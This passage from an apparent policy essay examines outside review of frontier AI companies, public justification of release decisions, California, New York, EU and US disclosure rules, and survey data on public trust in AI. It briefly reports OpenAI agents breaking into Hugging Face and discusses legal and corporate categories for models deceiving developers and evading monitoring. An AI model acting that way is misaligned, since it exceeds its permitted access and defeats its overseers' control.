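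Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the strongest, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, but its current terms do not give its reviewers that power.

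### Staff as a check from inside

Employees can see what a company is doing without being invited in. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it now guarantees them to only 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. If staff persuaded the board or the Trust that the public version hid something important, an outside review would become compulsory for a model that had crossed the research threshold.

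Anthropic promises to investigate reports of possible breaches and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This promise matters most to people whose complaints the company has already rejected.

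Boeing's experience suggests that such promises need testing. In November 2016 it surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent saw potential for undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing continued. Halting production might not have prevented the crashes, which the inquiries traced mainly to the aircraft's design, but a senior manager had raised a serious warning through the proper channel without effect. An AI company could run a survey like Boeing's every year and let an outside reviewer publish the results.

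### Does review only move the trust elsewhere?

A sceptic could object that the public is now being asked to trust METR's experts instead of Anthropic's. Hardly anyone can check METR's work either. In a passage SE Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

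With an outside review, the public still has to trust someone, but it no longer relies entirely on the company being competent, and honest even when honesty hurts its interests. A flaw goes unreported only if the company misses or hides it and the reviewer also misses it or keeps quiet. As an invented example, suppose a company overlooks a serious flaw in 20 per cent of its safety arguments, and a reviewer overlooks 30 per cent of those flaws. Only 6 per cent of the arguments then have a flaw nobody has caught. If the reviewer thinks so much like the company that it overlooks 80 per cent of the flaws, the figure is 16 per cent. Adding a reviewer from a different background, who catches half of the remaining flaws, would bring it down to 8 per cent. This is why a reviewer who thinks differently from the company can be more useful than an eminent one who doesn't.

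METR's record is mildly encouraging. It exposed a mistake that embarrassed Anthropic when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But METR has also assessed OpenAI, Google and Meta, and it helped develop the kind of policy that Anthropic follows, so a blind spot at METR could affect the whole industry. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its terms let it divide a risk report among reviewers by subject, so biologists, for instance, could read the part about biological weapons. Each part would then go to people who understand it, but might still have only one outside reviewer.

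## What the public is owed and what the law requires

Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic and read evidence that the company keeps from everyone else. That might be enough if the only purpose of openness were to catch mistakes. But some people want to see a company's reasons so that they can challenge its decision. Others think a company owes its reasons to anyone it puts at risk, or worry about how much power a few executives hold. Each of these arguments is a reason to disclose information to a different group of people.

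### Catching errors and challenging decisions

A company that wants to catch errors needs readers who can recognise them. Perhaps a few hundred people could find the flaw in an argument about whether a model helps novices make viruses, and the company could show it to some of them in private. Publishing the argument can help because nobody knows in advance who will spot the mistake. The person who noticed that GPT-5.2's impressive programming score came from only 15 problems was replying to a public post. But catching errors is no reason to publish for people who can't check the work. It is even a reason for secrecy if, as Nguyen fears, experts who must explain themselves to the public begin to act on worse reasons.

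A company can also get every fact right and still take a risk that it shouldn't. Nobody can argue that it gave too much weight to profit unless they know what it weighed. Accountability therefore requires readers, such as directors, regulators, judges and legislators, who can reverse the decision or punish the people who made it. It also requires outsiders who know enough to complain to them.

In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what AI models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). The signatories didn't think more disclosure would be enough, and also wanted binding standards and compulsory independent audits. That seems right as far as accountability goes, because even full disclosure doesn't let senators hold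 a company to account if they can't act on what they learn.

Outsiders sometimes learn the most important facts from leaks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails. Congress can demand such documents openly, and WilmerHale predicts in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that from January 2027 lawmakers will question AI companies about how they test models before release.

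### Reasons for the people at risk

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. A plan is unjust if announcing it would make everyone resist it and so cause it to fail. An AI company could hardly announce that it reads ambiguous test results generously whenever a launch is near, so it shouldn't act on that policy. Kant warned that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, since someone with enough power has no need to hide it. OpenAI openly says that it may lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, but that doesn't settle whether the policy is fair.

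John Rawls set a higher standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). People disagree deeply about religion and how to live, so he thought that when they use political power over each other on fundamental questions, they should give reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. A believer can't expect an atheist to accept scripture as grounds for a law. Similarly, a company can't expect someone who owns none of its shares to accept its share price as grounds for releasing a model that puts her in danger. She might accept other grounds, such as that the model will speed up medical research or that withholding it would protect nobody.

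Rawls was writing about the state, and a private firm owes the public no such justification for most products, because people who dislike them needn't buy them. But nobody can opt out of a pandemic that a model helped to start. Chemical plants also endanger people who never buy chemicals, and a government decides how much of that danger is acceptable. Where no government has decided this for AI, the company is making a public decision and should expect to justify it publicly.

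The readers in this case are the people at risk, which for a global catastrophe means everyone. They need a short, plain account, without the test prompts, of how large the company thinks the danger is, what it expects people to gain, and why it thinks the gain is worth the danger.

### Power in a few hands

OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Secrecy adds to such power because people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't prepare for it or argue for a different one.

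Governments can gain power over AI in the same way. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, whom officials approved one by one. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it was using and called for clear, public rules instead of changing orders.

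The White House later showed large companies a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this secrecy favours the big companies. The preview mostly excluded open-source developers, and a small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen. Checking concentrated power requires readers who don't depend on the decision-maker's goodwill, such as smaller rivals, opposition politicians and journalists, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission to return is not a good substitute for them.

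### Lessons from health-care rationing

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied a similar problem in American health care. Insurers had to refuse some treatments, patients could die as a result, and people did not agree on any principle for choosing which treatments to refuse. Daniels and Sabin argued in 1997 that people who disagree about the right answer could still accept a decision as fair if the process met four conditions:

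1. Publicity: the organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
3. Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation will revise it if they bring good evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: a regulator, or the organisation itself under voluntary rules, makes sure that the process meets the other conditions.

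Critics object that "fair-minded" is so vague that an organisation could dismiss anyone awkward as unfair-minded. But the conditions have proved practical enough for Britain's NICE to build its procedures around them. NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their price, and for many years it usually approved a drug if it cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. It publishes its committees' reasoning whether they approve or refuse a drug, and drug companies and patient groups can appeal before the guidance becomes final.

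NICE restricted the Alzheimer's drug donepezil to patients with moderate disease, partly because of a computer model of costs and benefits. It gave the manufacturers a read-only copy of the model. One of them, Eisai, sued, and in 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required a copy that the company could run. With the read-only copy, Eisai could read the calculation but couldn't change an assumption to see whether the conclusion changed. An AI company that publishes only its final risk estimate reveals even less, because its critics can't read the calculation at all.

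### GPT-6.2 Astra and the four conditions

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 partly met the publicity condition. The company published its tests, its safeguards and some unflattering results, but it did not say whether its Safety Advisory Group had recommended the release. It also said much less about the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, whereas NICE explains its refusals as well as its approvals.

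On relevance, people at risk would surely accept that OpenAI should ask whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. They would also want to know how much risk was left and what they were getting in return. An AI company that releases a model has more to justify than an insurer that refuses a treatment. The insurer can at least say that the money will help other patients in the same scheme, whereas the AI company's owners take much of the profit while strangers who may never use the model share the risk.

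The process was weakest on appeal. Outside evidence from SecureBio led OpenAI to replace one variant of the model before the launch, and OpenAI's board could have reversed the decision. But OpenAI's rules don't give the public a right to object or set aside time for objections. An appeal after the launch could still achieve something, because OpenAI can switch the model off. If a company publishes a model's weights, an appeal is useful only before publication.

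Until 2026, enforcement of these conditions depended on OpenAI itself. It now depends partly on Californian and European law, but neither gives outsiders a right to appeal.

### The case for secrecy

Some people don't think outsiders should be involved at all. In September 2026, Duball reports, President Trump praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was hard for anyone else to get into the models because "they're very complex". A more careful version of this argument compares AI experts to surgeons, who don't publish a reason for every incision and are trusted because patients and regulators can see how many people survive. Release decisions give almost no such feedback about catastrophes, so the public has much less reason to leave them entirely to experts.

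Secrecy is easier to defend when details would help an attacker. If a company publishes the prompts that defeated its filters, other people can use them. Biologists faced this problem in 2011, after two teams altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. But health agencies could use those details to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and nobody found a workable way to share them only with legitimate scientists. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of both papers and supported full publication, in one case by only 12 votes to 6.

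Companies also want to protect their trade secrets, and not only for profit. A detailed account of how a model speeds up research might help a less careful rival do the same. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing much of METR's best evidence. But a company could also use trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing test result, and outsiders who see only the redaction can't tell why it was made.

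In 1999 the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed that officials in a democracy may keep some things secret if the public can discuss the policy of keeping them secret. A police force can explain why it uses unmarked cars without saying where they are. An AI company can likewise explain why it withholds its test questions without publishing them, and readers can then argue about whether the explanation is good enough.

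California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), takes roughly this approach. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company might write that it had removed two pages of prompts because they still worked on other companies' models.

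Under SB 53, the company judges its own redactions, which is the law's weak point. American law on government files is stricter. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), an appeals court ruled that an agency must itemise what it withholds and justify each omission, so that the requester can dispute it and a judge can decide. The judge may also read the files in private. SB 53 requires the company to justify its redactions but doesn't assign anyone to check the justification. California's Attorney General might check it in a lawsuit if the company still had the full text.

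### What the law requires

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on what frontier developers must disclose, though New York's would not take effect until January 2027. The US federal government had only voluntary measures.

| | What the public gets | What only officials get | Who enforces it | Reasons for a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | No, only for redactions and changes to the framework |
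| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; in some cases, summaries of the framework and model report | Fuller framework and model report; incident reports | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, from companies that follow the Code, but mainly to officials |
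| US federal measures | Nothing compulsory | Early access to models, if companies agree | Nobody | No |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards and reviews them before a release. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

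The law sets no limit on acceptable risk and doesn't require a company to explain why it thought a release was worth the risk. A developer could comply by summarising its tests accurately and then releasing the model without further explanation. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and it makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable when a company puts it in the framework. That may discourage companies from promising much, and WilmerHale advises its clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments".

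The law also gives the public little information about a model that a company withheld. A developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish this kind of report on GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company assesses the catastrophic risks of using such a model internally, it sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Californians can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law, because the legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety.

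Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. Most of it covers events that injure someone or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether even the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies. From 2027, the public will get a yearly report on incidents that doesn't name the companies.

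SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or is breaking the law, they can tell the Attorney General or federal authorities. The company may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. This gives officials another way to learn the real reasons for a decision, but only if an employee is willing to report them.

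New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would have had to argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final version follows California's law much more closely. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes one large difference. Companies get 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules on what companies must report or publish, so New York could still require companies to publish their reasons without another law.

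AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says that Illinois's law, which the table leaves out, also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The paper defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test score into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to explain their decisions, since explanations can change as fast as the models do.

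### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

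The Code comes much closer to requiring a safety case. Before a model goes on sale in the EU, the developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that justification. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to state much the same conditions. But the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

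The Code therefore does more for accountability than for legitimacy, because the officials who can act on the reasons get to read them and the people at risk mostly don't. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can order a model off the market if the danger is serious enough. A company with $30 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But even a well-paid regulator can fail to understand the documents it receives, as the FAA did with Boeing's, and the public won't learn of that failure from a summary.

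### OpenAI's compliance document

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. The document uses California's definition of severe harm, so its threshold of $1 billion in damage is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The laws also made OpenAI write about dangers that it doesn't track separately in its Preparedness Framework. One is harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, and another is loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", as it does most of its risk levels for loss of control. It describes increasingly deceptive models but doesn't say how much deception would prevent a release, so readers still can't tell what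 standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

In the document, OpenAI is fairly candid about judgement. It says that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and that one round of tests shows only the minimum a model can do. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It may consult outside experts but doesn't promise to.

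OpenAI says it will release a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but it doesn't say what those levels are. It also promises to document why the risks are acceptable and when that justification might stop holding, as the Code requires, but it doesn't promise to publish the justification. If it failed to write one, it might be breaking its own framework and therefore California law, but only officials or employees would be likely to find out.

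OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for important changes to the framework within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The company thus offers public reasons where the law demands them, but keeps them in a private file where the law allows that. One company's document can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that a legislature that wants to know why a company released a model would have to require an explanation by law.

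### Washington

The federal government has chosen a more secretive approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests to identify which models need a closer look, and a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Reportedly, the order rules out a compulsory licence and the framework doesn't cover models with published weights. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubts that the framework is really voluntary, since a company could hardly refuse if the White House decided its model was a security risk.

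*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the framework was ready in August, the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to classify a test of whether a model can hack into power stations, but they don't apply to the rules on who conducts the review, how long it takes and how a company can dispute the result.

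At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to undergo independent audits and to have a board-level committee review internal reports on their safety controls. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start and Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found that nobody had announced any way to enforce it.

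Congress has considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Test scores alone can't prove that a company's steps are reasonable, so the company would have to explain its reasons. The government would also have to give reasons if a company took it to court.

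Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by 29 September. One obstacle to any federal law is disagreement over whether it should override state laws. The Senate draft would override them, and a House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the state laws. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda when the new Congress meets in January.

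## What makes the public trust such decisions

A law can make an AI company explain why it released a model, but people who read the explanation may trust the company less. That is bad only if the company deserved their trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long complained that people who want to "rebuild trust" in institutions ignore whether the institutions deserve it.

### Trust in the right people

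O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that sensible people want to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand and distrust those who aren't, rather than simply have more trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she mentions investors who trusted too much and gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Whether trust is justified also depends on the task. Someone might reasonably trust an AI company to run its tests properly without trusting it to decide how much risk other people should bear.

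Suppose 40 per cent of the public trusts each of two companies, one careful and one careless. If both hire better publicists and trust in each rises to 60 per cent, the careless company has gained trust it doesn't deserve. If both open their records instead, trust in the careful company might rise to 55 per cent while trust in the careless one falls to 15. Average trust would drop from 40 to 35 per cent, but a larger share of it would go to the company that deserves it. Pollsters and psychologists nearly always measure only the average, because measuring whether trust is well placed would require knowing who deserves it.

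In Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, O'Neill describes the supposed crisis of trust as more about what people tell pollsters than any active refusal to trust. AI is a good example. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) finds that about six in ten American adults have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet one in five gets medical advice from a chatbot.

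### Scientists and AI scientists

Most people trust scientists in general. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, conducted mostly in 2023. Their answers to questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views. Cologna and colleagues found no widespread lack of trust, though they warn that even a small distrustful minority may affect how governments use evidence.

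In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that American adults rated AI scientists less favourably than other kinds of scientists. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and a higher score in the table is always more favourable. The first two columns come from a survey of 1,716 people in February 2025, and the last from a survey of 1,538 people in November 2023.

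| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own field | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

People rated AI scientists only slightly below other scientists on competence, but much lower on trustworthiness and values. A company that responds to public distrust with more evidence of its technical skill is therefore addressing the smaller doubt. People also thought AI scientists' mistakes were caught about as reliably as climate scientists' mistakes. That may be too generous when a model is unreleased and hardly anyone outside the company can look for mistakes.

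Attitudes to AI scientists depended little on politics. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. This small gap may not last. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had hardly differed.

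### Where experts and the public disagree

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 51 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts.

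Experts trust AI companies only slightly more than the public does. According to eWeek, 55 per cent of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 per cent of the public. McClain and colleagues found this lack of confidence in 39 per cent of experts at private companies and 60 per cent of those at universities, who draw no salary from the industry and whose views were close to the public's. So although experts expect much more good from the technology than the public does, teaching the public what experts know might not raise its trust in the companies.

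Pew has since asked the public again, but not the experts. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 adults how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Only 8 per cent answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and 59 per cent answered "not too much" or "none", both unchanged from 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 per cent. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June were more concerned than excited about AI, two points more than a year earlier.

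### After the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks after that survey. By the end of September, distrust of both AI company leaders and politicians was high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had "not so much" and only 3 per cent had a lot. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September trusted neither party to handle AI well.

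The summer's incidents don't seem to have caused this distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, the figure was 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). As early as August 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

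People did come to care more about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August and 21 per cent in early October. Opinion of AI itself improved slightly over the last month of that period, with 46 per cent viewing it favourably, up from 42 per cent in September, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

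Navigator, a progressive polling group, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first, at 48 per cent, followed by a new federal agency at 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation got 21 per cent each, and 17 per cent of people trusted none of the options. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, scientific organisations and government regulators also ranked ahead of companies. Fathom (2025) found trust in independent experts across party lines.

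This is encouraging for external review, but "independent experts" is a flattering description that leaves out who the reviewers are and who funds them. Respondents may not have imagined reviewers who need a company's permission to return, or who know many of its staff socially. If a company advertises such a review as independent, it may gain trust that people meant for a different kind of reviewer. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues similarly that an audit should affect trust only by revealing, when done well, who deserves it and who doesn't.

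### Does openness raise trust?

Many advocates of open government have assumed that people will trust officials more if they can see them at work. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch researcher in public administration, tested this in an experiment published in 2010. Some participants read detailed minutes of a local council's discussions, some read a restricted version and some read nothing. Those who read the detailed minutes thought the council less competent than those who read nothing did, and those who read the restricted version thought it less honest.

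An AI company could face the same choice when it publishes a safety report. A full account of the doubts and last-minute repairs before a launch might make its staff look incompetent, and a heavily redacted one might make them look as if they had something to hide. We can't tell from the experiment whether readers of the minutes were mistaken. The council may have been less competent than people had supposed, in which case the fuller minutes improved readers' judgement.

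In experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, Grimmelikhuijsen and three colleagues (2013) found that openness had little effect on trust in government and sometimes lowered it, more so in South Korea. A review he co-wrote in 2017 covered 177 studies of government transparency from the previous 25 years. It found fairly good evidence that openness reduced corruption and improved financial management, but mixed effects on trust. A later meta-analysis by Qing Wang and Zhenhua Guan (2023) found a modest positive effect on trust. Some of the studies behind such averages measure only how open people think their government is and how much they trust it. People who already trust a government probably also assume that it is open, so these studies can overstate the effect of openness.

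Public trust also depends on what officials are open about. In 2014 Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues in Sweden compared letting people see how a group reached a decision with giving them only a careful justification afterwards. People were often content with a decision made in private if the decision-makers explained it well. An AI company that publishes its written case but keeps its meetings private may therefore lose little public trust, although an explanation can satisfy people without being true.

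### Admitting uncertainty

Executives sometimes fear that nobody will believe an estimate if they admit how uncertain it is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with five experiments on 5,780 people, including readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw the figure with a note that the true number could be higher or lower.

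People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in whoever produced them fell only slightly. Verbal warnings caused most of that fall, while numerical ranges caused little or none. A company that thinks its filters miss about 4 per cent of dangerous requests would therefore do better to write "between 2 and 7 per cent" than "about 4 per cent, though this is uncertain". The range is also more useful to anyone checking the company's work, because later tests can prove it wrong.

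These were mostly official statistics, which people can measure fairly well. Nobody knows whether readers would be as tolerant of a company that put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. If they trusted the company less, they might be right to, because a company that gives so wide a range doesn't know whether its model is safe.

### Disclosing the use of AI

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI in their work lost trust. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by about 16 per cent, investors' trust in a company that used it in advertising by 18 per cent, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who used it by 20 per cent. Yet in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 76 per cent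 of Americans thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants.

In one experiment, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed a person's undisclosed use of AI. A professor who discloses using AI therefore loses some trust compared with one who hides it successfully, but less than one who gets caught. The participants may have objected to the use of AI rather than to its disclosure.

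AI companies and their reviewers use AI to analyse their own tests, and disclosing this can reduce trust in their findings. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, disclosed how heavily they had relied on AI and described a mistake it had made. Readers had good reason to trust the report a little less after this disclosure, but without it they would have known less about the report's weaknesses.

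### John's case against openness

In 2018 the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John published a paper with the subtitle "Against Transparency, Openness, Sincerity and Honesty". John starts from the fact that most people can't check scientific claims and have to rely on scientists. He thinks that to do so, a layperson must believe both that scientists make a claim only when it meets their community's standards and that those standards are good enough for her to accept the claim too.

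A member of the public may wrongly think that real scientists never argue about what to leave out of a graph or want a particular result. If scientists then open their work, she will see them doing these things and conclude that they are unreliable. But ordinary good science involves a lot of argument and judgement, so they may be reliable, in which case openness has destroyed trust they deserved. John concludes that scientists have no general duty to be open.

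His premise is plausible. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites evidence that Americans generally admire science but know little about how it happens, and that many can't name a living scientist. People may know even less about AI evaluations. Someone who thinks a safety test has a clear pass or fail, like a car inspection, could be shocked to learn that Anthropic went back to five of the 16 staff it surveyed to ask what their answers meant. Asking people to clarify confusing answers is normal, but Anthropic also counted someone who never directly answered the question as a "no", which was a mistake. If a company withholds such details to keep people from misunderstanding the harmless ones, it also hides its mistakes.

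The usual reply to John is that concealing a fact damages trust more than disclosing it if people find out. Suppose, to use invented figures, that disclosing an awkward fact would lower trust in a company by 5 points, and being caught hiding it would lower trust by 25. Concealment then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. AI companies can't count on a chance that low, because journalists have already seen OpenAI's internal emails, and researchers move between companies or resign and speak publicly.

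This reply doesn't cover a company that is very good at keeping secrets, and O'Neill's distinction gives a better answer in that case. John's argument justifies secrecy only for people who are reliable, but a careless company can use it just as easily and may sincerely believe it applies. Outsiders who see nothing can't tell a reliable company from a careless one. A company that thinks the public would misunderstand its methods could at least show them to reviewers who would understand them.

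### The climate emails

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In the most famous one, from 1999, the climatologist Phil Jones wrote that he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperature estimates from tree rings, which after about 1960 no longer matched thermometer readings. Jones had replaced the later estimates with thermometer readings in a graph for the cover of a report, but the email sounded as if he had covered up a fall in temperatures.

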